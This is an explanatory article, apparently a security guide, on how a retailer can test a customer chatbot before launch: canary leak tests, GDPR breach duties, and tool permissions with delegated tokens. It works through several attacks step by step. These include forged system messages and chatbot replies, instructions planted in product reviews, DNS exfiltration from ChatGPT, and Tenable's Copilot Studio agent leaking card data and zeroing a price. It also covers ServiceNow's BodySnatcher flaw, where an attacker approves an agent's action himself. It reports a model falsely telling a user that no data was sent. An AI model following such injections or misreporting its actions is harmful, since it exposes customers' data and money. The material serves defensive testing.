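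The website and the software that support staff use should both turn any code in a reply into harmless text before displaying it. They can also use a content security policy to limit where the browser loads scripts and images from. This limit matters because a reply can leak data without containing any code. If the page loads images from any address the model writes, an injected instruction can make the model put private text into an image address, and the browser will send that text out when it requests the image.

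Servers need similar limits. ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had blocked that environment from connecting directly to the internet. However, it could still look up domain names, which is how a computer finds a website's numerical address. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that attackers could hide data in these lookups and collect it on their own server. A user could trigger this by pasting in a malicious prompt that a website recommended as a productivity trick, or just by using a customised version of ChatGPT that an attacker had built.

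The researchers demonstrated the second method with a fake "personal doctor". A user uploaded laboratory results, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem when Check Point reported it, and finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Fixing this kind of leak requires network rules that cover lookups as well as direct connections. The retailer's chatbot doesn't need to run code, so the retailer can leave that function out.

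### Real leaks and invented details

If a chatbot mentions a Mrs Harris of 14 Mill Lane, it may have leaked a customer's address or made one up. Language models produce likely text, so they can invent a plausible customer by combining a common surname with a common street name. A tester can start by checking the company's records for the details. A match on the surname alone is weak evidence, since a large shop has many customers called Harris, but a match on name, street and order number is unlikely to be a coincidence.

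Asking again helps a little, because invented details often change between attempts. But a consistent answer can still be false: some models kept naming the wrong company as their developer. The model's own explanation is even less reliable. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT told the user that the laboratory results had not been sent anywhere while the attacker's server was receiving data from them.

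The best evidence is the text the server gave the model. If that text includes Mrs Harris's record, the leak is real and the tester knows where to look next. If it doesn't, the address may have come from training or a cached answer, or the model may have made it up.

Testers can settle most of these doubts in advance by planting a canary record, which is an invented record with a unique mark that lets them recognise any leak of it. The mark might be a code of 12 random characters, each drawn from a set of 32. That gives 32¹², or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible codes, so even a million guesses would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting the right one. If the code appears even once in the wrong account, that is strong proof of a leak, as long as the testers never typed it there themselves.

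### A test with two accounts

The retailer can create two customer accounts, A and B, and open them in separate browsers. Its team plants a different code in each place where the system keeps A's data, so that a leaked code shows where it came from. The team then tries to retrieve each code while logged in as B.

| Route | What the team plants for A | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | An order with a code in the delivery note | Asks for A's order by name and by number, in several different ways |
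| Conversation number | A finished chat containing a code | Sends A's conversation number in place of its own |
| Document search | A staff note about A | Asks a question that closely matches the note |
| Memory | A preference that the chatbot saves | Asks what the chatbot remembers, then claims to be A |
| Cached answer | A question whose answer contains a code | Asks the same question straight afterwards, then rewords it |

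A company that sells its chatbot to other businesses should repeat the test with A and B at two different client companies. If the company trains on past chats, it also has to add a code to those chats before training and then question the finished model to check whether it reveals the code.

Before B starts, A should ask for each of its own records and receive it. Otherwise, B may get none of A's records only because someone had switched off document search in the test system, and the team would mistake this for a pass.

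The test fails if a code reaches B in any form, including in a translation, in an email or in data that the browser receives but doesn't display. It also fails if the code enters B's hidden context, even if the model leaves it out of the reply. In that case, only the model's training and instructions protect the record, and a request to reformat it may get past them.

Some replies reveal only that a record exists. If a shop's chatbot tells a user, "That order belongs to another customer," the user learns almost nothing about that customer. But if a clinic's chatbot gives the same kind of reply about a named person's appointment, it has disclosed that she is a patient, and the clinic should count this as a failure.

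A test with two people taking turns at their keyboards would probably have missed the ChatGPT fault, which depended on cancelled requests and busy shared connections. The team should therefore repeat the cache test while a program runs many other sessions and cancels some of their requests midway. The two-person test would also have missed the Lenovo flaw, which worked through the support agent's browser. To check for that kind of flaw, a tester can have the chatbot produce a reply containing harmless code and an image address on the company's own test server, then open the conversation once as a customer and once as an agent. If the code runs or the test server receives a request, the website is treating the model's output as trusted.

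### Why one leak is enough

One reproducible case of a customer's data reaching another customer is enough to block a launch. Ordinary code should keep customers' data apart every time, so if a canary planted in one customer's account turns up in another's, a check is missing or broken. A chatbot that gets one delivery date in a thousand wrong may still be fit to launch, because nobody expects the model to be perfect and the shop can correct a wrong date.

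A single leak of one customer's data to another should stop a launch, even if the failure rate in testing is low. If the leak occurred in one test conversation in 10,000, a shop with 5,000 conversations a day would expose a customer's data about every two days. Leaks could be far more frequent than that, because anyone who discovers how the leak works can trigger it on purpose.

The team has to reproduce the leak, usually by repeating the steps, to rule out mistakes such as a tester still being signed in to account A. A timing fault may not recur on demand, so a record that traces the code from A's data to B's screen should count too. If the team has neither, it should still hold the launch until it finds out why a code that nobody could have guessed appeared where it should not be.

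A company has no excuse for launching with a leak that its team has already found, because it would be knowingly exposing its customers to it. But there is good reason not to demand proof that no leak exists. Every system with personal data carries some risk of a breach, and a company that insisted on zero risk would never launch anything. The ChatGPT fault, for example, was in a library that other people maintained, and a careful team could easily have overlooked it.

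Once they knew about such a risk, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and Asana kept its connector closed for almost two weeks, although Asana had no evidence that anyone had seen another client's data. Both companies interrupted something customers were already using, which is usually more disruptive than delaying a launch. Even the developer who dismissed most of the Eurostar findings considers exposing someone else's data a real vulnerability.

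No model resists every prompt injection, but a company can still launch under this rule by changing the system around the model. If an injected instruction gets the canary out once in fifty tries, the retailer can remove the model's access to the record or its means of sending the data out. The rest of the chatbot can often launch on time. If the canary leaks through memory, the retailer can switch memory off. If the fault is in a supplier's software and no patch exists, the retailer can add its own check that the data belongs to the user who asked, then run the test again.

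### The duty to notify

In Europe, a cross-user leak after launch can also trigger a legal deadline. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that the definition of a personal data breach in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A caching fault can therefore qualify even if nobody attacked the system.

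Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, puts the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the retailer. The retailer must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If it takes longer, it must give reasons. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. According to Helbing, the company must also inform the people affected if the risk is high.

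The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. The company can supply the details in phases, and it must document every breach, including those it does not have to report. A stranger seeing a delivery address may pose little risk to most customers but could endanger someone hiding from a violent partner, so the retailer should not rely on the exception before it knows whose data got out.

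A supplier that handles data on the retailer's behalf is a processor and must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay, but the law doesn't set a limit in hours. Asana found its bug on 4 June but notified customers on 16 June. Until that day, its status page listed only maintenance, according to the notices reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). A client could hardly have reported a breach it hadn't heard of, so it would be wise for a retailer to include a fixed notification period in its contract.

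The EU may relax these rules. European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sets out the European Commission's proposal to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), from a law firm, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, supported the longer deadline in October 2026. The Council also wants to limit the reporting duty to breaches likely to result in a high risk. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), also from a law firm, reported in late November that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The 72-hour rule therefore still applied. The UK's own version of the GDPR has the same 72-hour deadline, which the EU's reform would not change.

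A company that reports a breach on time can still be fined for poor security. In June 2025, SANS NewsBites reported that the UK's data protection authority had fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million for inadequate security after attackers obtained the data of nearly 160,000 UK residents. That breach was much larger than a single leaked address and involved no chatbot. But a company that launched with a leak it had found in its own tests would struggle to argue that its security was adequate.

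Finding a canary in the wrong account does not start the 72-hour deadline by itself, because the record describes no real person. But if staff or pilot customers have already used the system with real records, the same fault may have exposed some of those records. The company then needs to check its logs at once, since the deadline runs from when it becomes aware of a breach.

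## Which steering by simple prompts should stop a launch?

One reproducible leak of another customer's data is enough to delay a chatbot's launch. The same rule would not work for steering, because language models sometimes depart from their instructions. A customer who gets the retailer's chatbot to write a poem about her cat has steered it out of scope, but nobody would delay a launch over that. If she claims that the shop now refunds late parcels twice and the chatbot pays her twice, the shop has a good reason to wait. The same weakness in the model may cause both failures, so a launch team has to consider what the steering leads to and how easily a customer can do it.

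### From free poems to unauthorised refunds

For a typical shop, the consequences of steering run from off-topic text, through harmful text and false promises, to unauthorised actions.

The main harm from off-topic text is its cost, since the company pays for every answer the model writes. The business magazine Fast Company describes a trend of using companies' chatbots as free general assistants, though some of the best-known examples are probably fakes. In 2026, posts claiming that McDonald's customer service assistant could debug Python code reportedly drew 1.6 million views. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this. In March, a Chipotle spokeswoman had dismissed a similar post as Photoshopped and said the company's bot did not use generative AI. Companies have an interest in denying such stories, but Chipotle's denial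 is credible if its bot has no language model, because such a bot cannot write programs on request. A launch team should not treat viral screenshots as evidence of how often steering succeeds.

Researchers at Lasso Security found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, would answer almost any question, at Amazon's expense. Reddit users claimed that it ran on Anthropic's Claude behind a simple keyword filter and that they could talk it out of its role.

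Rufus also produced harmful text. In one test that Fast Company describes, it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to get dangerous chemicals. In another, it suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. The harm depends on what the answer adds to an ordinary web search and on who reads it. A wrong answer from a pharmacy's chatbot about combining two medicines could do far more damage than a false promise of a refund, so a pharmacy should rank harmful text higher among its risks than a clothes shop does.

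A false promise can cost the company or a customer money. In late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to commit to selling a $76,000 car for one dollar. Air Canada's chatbot, without any such trick, described a discount arrangement that did not exist, and a customer bought full-price tickets expecting a partial refund later. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian civil tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

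The Air Canada ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but it matters more for a launch decision because it concerned a wrong answer rather than an attack. Someone who tricks a chatbot into offering a car for a dollar can hardly claim to have believed the offer, whereas Air Canada's customer believed the chatbot and paid based on its answer. A false promise in reply to an honest question is therefore usually more expensive than one obtained by a trick.

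Unauthorised actions are the most serious consequence for most companies, because the money or the parcel may be gone before anyone reads the conversation. In all the public cases above, the chatbots produced only words, so the best evidence on actions comes from experiments.

### Seventeen plugins on 10,000 websites

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied the chatbots that small businesses and organisations put on their websites with plugins. These ready-made add-ons connect a website to a rented model, so the owner can set up a chatbot without programming one.

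They chose 17 plugins. Seven were for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and ten worked on any site. They searched the WordPress marketplace, which returned 116 results, and dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, used no LLM, wrote articles instead of chatting, would not run in their laboratory or could not use the website's own data. They found the other ten through search engines and blog posts that compared products.

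Each plugin leaves a recognisable mark in a page's code. The researchers looked for these marks in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38.3 million domains, and found them on 10,417 websites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites at random, only 125 had a chatbot that replied, which suggests that the 2024 list included about 6,500 working chatbots. Among the other 75 sites, the most common problem they identified was that the owner had run out of credit with OpenAI.

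The study left out large business platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers considered, without testing, generally less prone to these flaws. Their counts therefore describe small organisations and do not measure how common the flaws are in systems that big companies buy or build. At least one large company's chatbot, Eurostar's, had one of the main flaws the study found.

### Forged conversations

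Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 websites, trusted the conversation history that the visitor's browser sent, as Eurostar's chatbot did. An attacker could insert fake chatbot replies into that history. With seven of the eight, the attacker could also give a message the developer's authority just by labeling it as a system message.

The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. They asked each chatbot for its system prompt, since this changed nothing on the site. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56% and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. They didn't have the real system prompts to compare with the replies, so they counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like a developer's instructions.

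For everything riskier, they built a chatbot of their own. It played a sales agent for a maker of water bottles and drew on 35 of the company's product pages. They ran it on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google, with three system prompts modelled on those they had recovered:

- a loose prompt, which gave the chatbot its role and a friendly manner but set no firm limits
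- a strict prompt, which also forbade any task unrelated to that role
- a specific prompt, which added that coding was one of the forbidden tasks

One attack tried to make the chatbot write a short computer program. Another tried to misuse a tool that notified staff when a customer mentioned certain topics. This second attack counted as a success only if the chatbot sent the attacker's link to a channel the whole organisation could read. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

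In their summary, unauthorised tasks such as coding succeeded in 25–100% of cases when attackers could forge roles and in 0–25% when they could not. They report that forging raised success rates three- to eightfold overall. The detailed results, averaged over the models, show where that increase matters.

| Attack | How the attacker delivers it | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
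| Writing a program | Typed as an ordinary user | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing a program | Forged chatbot reply | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Writing a program | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Misusing the tool | Typed as an ordinary user | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Misusing the tool | Forged chatbot reply | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Misusing the tool | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | 30% | 40% | 60% |

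A strict prompt stopped ordinary users from getting free programming help in every run, but it did nothing to stop them from misusing the tool. A likely reason is that the prompt forbids tasks outside the chatbot's role, and sending notifications is part of that role. The attacker only changes the channel and the text. Kaya and colleagues conclude that developers must harden a tool's instructions separately. When they had a model rewrite those instructions to rule out such changes, attack success fell by 40–75%, so at least a quarter of the previously successful attacks still worked.

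The average rate of tool misuse by ordinary users was about 37%, but no single model was close to that rate. The three Google models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in all ten runs, whichever system prompt they had. The other seven did so in at most two. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the wording of the system prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool when the attack came in a user's message, but always did when the same attack came in a forged chatbot reply. A launch team that tested this model only by typing into the chat window would have wrongly concluded that the tool was safe.

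These rates should not be applied to a chatbot launched today. Some newer models resist much better, as McCauley and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. On the other hand, the researchers used simple attacks and did not adapt them to each defence, as a determined attacker would. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a model that gives way one time in five would resist in all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The comparisons between settings are more reliable than the individual rates, especially where a model never gave way in one setting and always did in another.

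The forging flaw has a simple fix in ordinary code. The server can keep the conversation and ignore the browser's version, or sign each message so that a forged one fails the check. The researchers warned the eight developers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin, used by about half the affected websites, kept conversations on its server. Another developer replied that some customers' workflows depended on modifying messages. That developer's plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery.

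### Instructions in a product review

A shop's chatbot can also receive an attacker's text through an innocent customer's question. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy the website's visible text to help the chatbot answer questions, and they did not distinguish the shop's product descriptions from reviews by strangers. An instruction planted in a review could then affect every customer who asked about that product until someone removed the instruction.

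To find out how many shops were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 showed them on their product pages. The researchers asked the 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a product, and 13 gave details from the reviews. The researchers hadn't planted any text, so the result shows that strangers' text reached the model in 13 of the 100 shops, not that anyone had exploited this. The true number may be higher, since they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss individual customers.

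In the laboratory, the researchers planted a review that praised a water bottle and then told the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the links. An innocent customer then asked about the bottle. With the strict system prompt, the attack succeeded in about a third of runs when the software added the retrieved text to the system prompt, and in 6% when the text arrived as a tool result, which models give the least authority. Seven of the plugins inserted retrieved text in the system role.

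More capable models did worse when the review was part of the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction in nine runs out of ten, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku followed it in none. Kaya and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at following instructions wherever they appear. A retailer that upgrades its model may therefore make this weakness worse and should repeat the test afterwards.

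The simplest protection is to leave reviews out of the text that the chatbot searches. The researchers wrote a program that finds the parts of a page where customers post. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts every time, with one false alarm, for about five cents a page. If customers want other buyers' opinions, the shop can keep the reviews and supply them as tool results, but given the 6%, some attacks will still work.

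### Why "no successful injection" cannot be the rule

It may never be possible to stop every injection, so a manager who waits until none succeeds might never launch. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security. Language models, he writes, have no equivalent of a database's parameterised queries, which keep instructions separate from data. Developers can train a model to prefer some instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks, but all of these add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

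David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, predicts that injection may well never be fully preventable in the way that database injection is. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for chatbots, OWASP's 2026 entry on injection also states that there is currently no clean equivalent of the database fix. The results of Guo and colleagues are consistent with this, since special training made successful attacks rarer but did not end them.

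A rule of "no successful injection" would therefore block every launch if the testers were good enough. In practice, it would do worse by rewarding companies for testing badly. Suppose two teams test the same chatbot, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. A team that makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes and approving the launch. A team that makes 500 attempts has less than a 1% chance, so the more careful team will almost certainly have to delay.

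Adding filters until the attacks stop would not make the rule workable either. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword a request in endless ways, and against products whose makers claim to "stop" injection. If the Reddit users were right about Rufus, people got past its keyword filter by rewording their requests.

### What a successful injection can reach

The alternative, which OWASP advises, is to assume that an injection has succeeded and ask what the attacker can now do. David C explains the reasoning with an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked by a user into using authority that the user lacks. The retailer's chatbot fits the description because its refund tool can draw on the shop's money and the customer cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently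 confusable". When such a model can use tools, he says, the harm from an injection is as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

A launch team can turn that into a test by imagining that the retailer replaces the model with a web form for each tool. The forms have the same fields that the model fills in. The team then asks what a dishonest signed-in customer could do with them.

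If the address form accepts any order number, a customer can redirect a stranger's parcel, and the launch has to wait. If the retailer's code accepts only her own orders, she gains nothing by tricking the chatbot, because she is already allowed to change her own address.

The refund form is harder. Even if it accepts only her own orders and no more than £50, she could use it to claim £50 on every order she has ever placed, including those that arrived on time, because only the model's judgment prevents undeserved refunds. If 50 customers a day found this out and each claimed once, the shop would lose £2,500 a day. The shop could make the tool pay only when the carrier has marked a parcel as lost, have staff approve each refund, or accept losses up to a fixed daily total. If its only safeguard is a system prompt that tells the model to be careful with refunds, the shop should not launch the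 chatbot, since stricter prompts did not reduce tool misuse at all in the plugin study.

If the chatbot reads text from strangers, the team also has to consider what those strangers could do with its tools. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Someone who posts a review has no right to change a customer's delivery address, so after reading reviews the chatbot shouldn't be able to either, at least until the customer confirms the change on an ordinary page. This is inconvenient for a customer who asks about a kettle and then wants to correct her address, and many shops will find it easier to keep reviews away from a chatbot that has such tools.

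The same approach sometimes implies that a company should not use a language model for the task. David C says the same of systems whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The retailer might decide that customers should request refunds through a normal form, with the chatbot only telling them where to find it.

A team that assumes every injection succeeds should still care how often that happens, because a model that follows one injection in a thousand causes less trouble than one that follows them all. David C recommends reducing both the likelihood and the impact. The limits on what tools can do, which reduce the impact, have to work before launch, while the company can keep improving the model's resistance afterwards.

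A more serious objection is that limits on tools do not stop false promises. A chatbot with no tools can still tell a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat when the shop allows 14. The shop can reduce this danger by having its server insert the official returns policy whenever the subject comes up, so the model doesn't phrase the terms itself. It can also send questions about compensation to staff. Neither measure is complete, because the model may bring up refunds when answering a different question. The launch decision therefore has to depend partly on how often the chatbot makes false promises in normal use.

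### What "simple" adds

A prompt is simple if someone without technical skill could arrive at it within a few tries by typing ordinary sentences. The exact limit is a matter of judgment, but five tries would be reasonable. Simplicity matters because other customers will type much the same thing without meaning any harm. The Chevrolet visitor told the chatbot to agree with whatever he said. A customer who writes "please just say yes, can I still return this?" is also asking the chatbot to agree, and she will believe the answer.

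If one customer in a thousand happens to use wording that produces a false promise, a shop's chatbot that handles 5,000 conversations a day will make about five such promises daily, even if nobody attacks it. Customers will rarely use a trick that depends on encoded text or an elaborate invented story by accident, so its frequency depends on how many people want to try it and whether someone posts the method online.

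OWASP's definition of excessive agency, as Respan summarises it, likewise covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model misbehave. A customer might write, "My last two parcels never came, sort it out," when one parcel is lost and the other is due tomorrow. If the chatbot refunds both, the shop loses money just as it would if the customer were trying to defraud it.

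Ease and consequence together give the retailer a way to sort what its testers find.

| Consequence | Example at the retailer | When it should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic text | The chatbot writes a customer's homework | Hardly ever, provided that the shop caps how much each person can use |
| Harmful text | It tells a 15-year-old how to buy alcohol | If an ordinary question or a few plain attempts produce it |
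| False promise | It offers 90 days for returns instead of 14 | If honest questions produce it, or a few plain attempts produce a promise that a customer would believe |
| Unauthorised action | It refunds an order that arrived on time | If testers find any way to cause it, unless the shop has capped the loss at a sum it accepts |

The standard is stricter for unauthorised actions than for what the chatbot says, because the company can limit actions with code. If a tester obtains an undeserved refund, even if it takes a forged conversation and two days of work, this shows that the company had no safeguard against such refunds except the model. Others who learn the method can repeat it in minutes.

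The forging flaw should therefore stop the launch of a chatbot with tools that rely on the model's judgment. It matters much less on a help chatbot without tools, such as Eurostar's, and customers can use the chatbot while the developer fixes the flaw.

Harmful text is the hardest to judge, because no code can check every sentence for danger and the damage varies between companies. If a clothes shop's chatbot gives poor advice about headaches, the shop can correct its instructions within the week. But a pharmacy whose chatbot gives ordinary customers the same advice should not launch it, or should limit it to questions about opening hours and stock, until a pharmacist has approved its answers about medicines.

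## On whose authority does the chatbot call a tool?

When the retailer's chatbot issues a refund, it pays out the retailer's money at the request of a customer who could not withdraw it herself. The refund service must therefore check who is asking and what refund that person is entitled to. The model can't reliably provide this information because it has only the text of the conversation, much of which the customer wrote.

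### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using rights that its user lacks. The classic example is a compiler on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics, and customers could name a file for its debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had the right to change that file even though the customer did not, and it had no way to check whose permission it was using.

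A customer could mislead the compiler only through a file name, whereas any sentence in a conversation can mislead a language model. The remedy in both cases is for the software that guards the file or the order to judge each request by the rights of the person who made it, not by the wider rights of the program that passed it on.

### Shared accounts and delegated rights

The quickest way to connect a chatbot to company records is a service account, which is a login for a program. The retailer's server would sign in to the order system as "chatbot", with permission to read and refund every order, and use that login for all customers. The order system could not block one customer from accessing another's order, because every request would come from the same account. Its records would show only that "chatbot" had paid a refund.

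Giving the chatbot a customer's own password is no better. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often do this with AI agents, and that nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted.

With delegated rights, the chatbot acts for the signed-in customer and can do only what both it and the customer are allowed to do. Suppose a customer can view her orders, change their delivery addresses and close her account, and the shop lets the chatbot view orders and change delivery addresses for any customer. The chatbot can then view her orders and change their addresses. It can't close her account, because the shop hasn't given it that right, and it can't view or change another customer's orders while acting for her, because she isn't allowed to.

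Companies usually put delegation into practice with access tokens, which are short signed messages that state what the holder may do. They have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads. In an arrangement called token exchange, the server trades proof of the customer's sign-in for a much narrower permission:

1. The customer signs in, and her browser receives a session cookie.
2. The model requests a tool call. The chatbot's server checks the cookie, then sends proof of her session and its own credentials to the authorization server, the program that issues access tokens.
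3. The authorization server returns a token that identifies her as the customer and the chatbot as the program acting for her. The token works only at the order service, only for reading orders and only for five minutes.
4. The chatbot's server attaches the token to the request. The model never receives it, so nobody can talk the model into revealing it.
5. The order service checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the permission. It then looks up whether the order belongs to her.

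The last step is easy to leave out. A token that permits a user to read orders doesn't specify which orders, so a service that checks only the token will show that user anyone's orders. Asana's connector may have failed this way, if Lee Neely was right that it checked the type of data but not whose it was.

The token's short life limits the damage if someone steals it. Most access tokens work for whoever holds them, and NIST points out that developers often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A stolen five-minute token expires within minutes, but a permanent key works until someone notices the theft. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it holds a separate secret key, so a stolen token is not enough on its own. Another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can narrow the permission, for example to one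 refund on one order.

Some work still requires a service account. If the retailer sends customers a nightly email about late parcels, no customer is signed in to delegate authority. The retailer can give that job its own account, with permission to read delivery dates and send one fixed message.

### One refund request in two designs

Suppose customer 2207 wants a refund on order 7731, for which customer 5012 paid £400. He falsely tells the chatbot that he is a supervisor and that the shop has already approved the refund.

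In the unsafe design, the refund tool has four fields for the model to fill in: customer number, order number, amount and the email address that will receive the money as store credit. The system prompt tells the model to refund only the customer's own orders, up to £50. The story about the supervisor leads the model to enter 5012, 7731, £400 and the attacker's address. Even if the tool checks that order 7731 belongs to customer 5012, the attacker still receives the £400, because the attacker supplied both numbers and they match.

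In the safe design, the tool has only two fields, order number and amount. The server adds the customer number from the session, and ordinary code pays only if both of these conditions hold:

- owner of the order = customer in the session
- requested amount + earlier refunds on the order ≤ £50

Given the same story, the model still requests a £400 refund on order 7731. The server rejects the request because the order belongs to 5012 and the session belongs to 2207. It gives the same reply as for an order that doesn't exist, so the attacker doesn't learn that the order is real. The second condition counts earlier refunds because the attacker could otherwise collect £50 repeatedly on an order of his own.

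If both conditions hold, the server shows the customer a confirmation outside the chat, with the order and amount taken from its own records. She clicks a button, her browser sends the click with her session cookie, and the server refunds the displayed amount to the card she paid with. The website must not run code from the chatbot's replies, because an injected script could click the button for her. Eurostar's and Lenovo's websites both ran such code.

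| What the manipulated model requests | Unsafe design | Safe design |
|---|---|---|
| £400 refund on a stranger's order | Pays the attacker | Rejects it because the order isn't his |
| New address for a stranger's parcel | Sends the parcel to the attacker | Rejects it because the order isn't his |
| £400 refund on the attacker's own order | Pays him | Rejects it because it exceeds the cap |
| £50 refund on his own order, which arrived on time | Pays him | Pays him after he confirms |
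| New address for an honest customer's own parcel, after the chatbot reads an instruction planted in a review | Sends the parcel to the attacker | Shows her the new address and waits for her to confirm |

The identity check doesn't help in the last two cases. In the fourth, the order really is his, so the shop must limit undeserved refunds by other means. In the fifth, the session and the order both belong to the honest customer, so the request passes the check. Delegation stops an attacker from using the shop's rights, but text written by a stranger can still make the chatbot misuse the customer's rights.

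### A travel agent that sold a trip for nothing

Tenable, a security company, tested a design close to the unsafe one using Microsoft Copilot Studio, which lets employees build AI agents without programming. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that could create, look up and change bookings in a SharePoint file. The researchers filled the file with invented customers and card details. According to SecurityBrief UK, they instructed the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking.

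The agent refused to list the actions it could perform when the researchers first asked, but listed them all after they slightly reworded the request. They then asked for bookings 23 to 25 and received each customer's card details. They had given the agent an action that fetched one booking and withheld one that fetched several, expecting this to limit what users could see, but the agent ran the single-booking action three times.

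They also got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The permission to edit a booking covered every field, including the price. An ownership check would not have prevented this, because customers are allowed to change their own bookings. The code must also check which fields they may change. Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if that means splitting up the data.

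Tenable, which sells software for protecting AI systems, built the agent and chose its permissions. The test involved no real customers, and Tenable reported no success rates. The result therefore can't show how many Copilot Studio agents have these weaknesses, but it shows what can go wrong when the identity check is an instruction to the model. A model that follows such an instruction can only ask questions and judge the answers, while SharePoint returns any booking the agent requests.

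### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow makes software that large organisations use for support requests and other internal work. The software checked users' identities outside the model, but an outsider could pass the check with an email address. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw, named it BodySnatcher and reported it in October 2025.

ServiceNow had added new channels that let outside AI agents send messages to its chatbot. Each channel required a fixed secret to prove that the message came from an approved program. But the secret was the same at every organisation that used the software, so anyone who learned it could message the chatbot at any of them. ServiceNow's code then identified the sender by an email address in the message, without asking for a password or second factor. If an outsider supplied an administrator's address, the system treated them as that administrator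 for the rest of the conversation.

With the false identity alone, an attacker could do little more than send support staff a misleading request in someone else's name, because replies went to an address he didn't control. But ServiceNow shipped an example AI agent with a tool that could create a record in any table of the database. Costello used the false identity to get this agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator. He then reset the new user's password on the ordinary "forgot password" page and signed in with full control.

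ServiceNow had set this tool to wait for human approval before each change. The approval request appeared in the conversation, where Costello couldn't see it, but he waited eight to ten seconds and sent another message in the administrator's name telling the agent to proceed. An approval step doesn't stop someone who can approve their own request under the same false identity.

The model followed instructions from someone whom ServiceNow's code had identified as an administrator, and it acted with that administrator's rights, as delegation requires. Nobody had to fool the model, so a test of its resistance to prompt injection could have produced a perfect score without revealing the flaw.

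ServiceNow rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10 in the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), published on 12 January 2026. It had updated the systems it hosts in October, within a week of the report. Two days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so it has a commercial interest in that claim, but the proof of concept is detailed and ServiceNow's own rating also indicates a serious flaw.

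ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that organisations may have built equally powerful agents, and advises them to require a second factor before linking an outside user to an account. It also recommends switching off unused agents, because an active agent was open to this attack even if it wasn't connected to a chat channel.

The retailer could make a similar mistake if it let customers write to the chatbot by email. The sender's address is easy to forge, so the server shouldn't treat it as proof of identity. The server can answer general questions straight away, but should send the customer a link to the normal sign-in page before looking up an order.

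### What NIST and the Model Context Protocol require

Neither NIST nor the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the connector standard that Asana used, provides a complete set of rules for a customer chatbot. NIST began in February 2026 with a list of questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how an agent should receive authority from a user and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need. The first stage of the project covers only agents inside companies and leaves public-facing ones for later.

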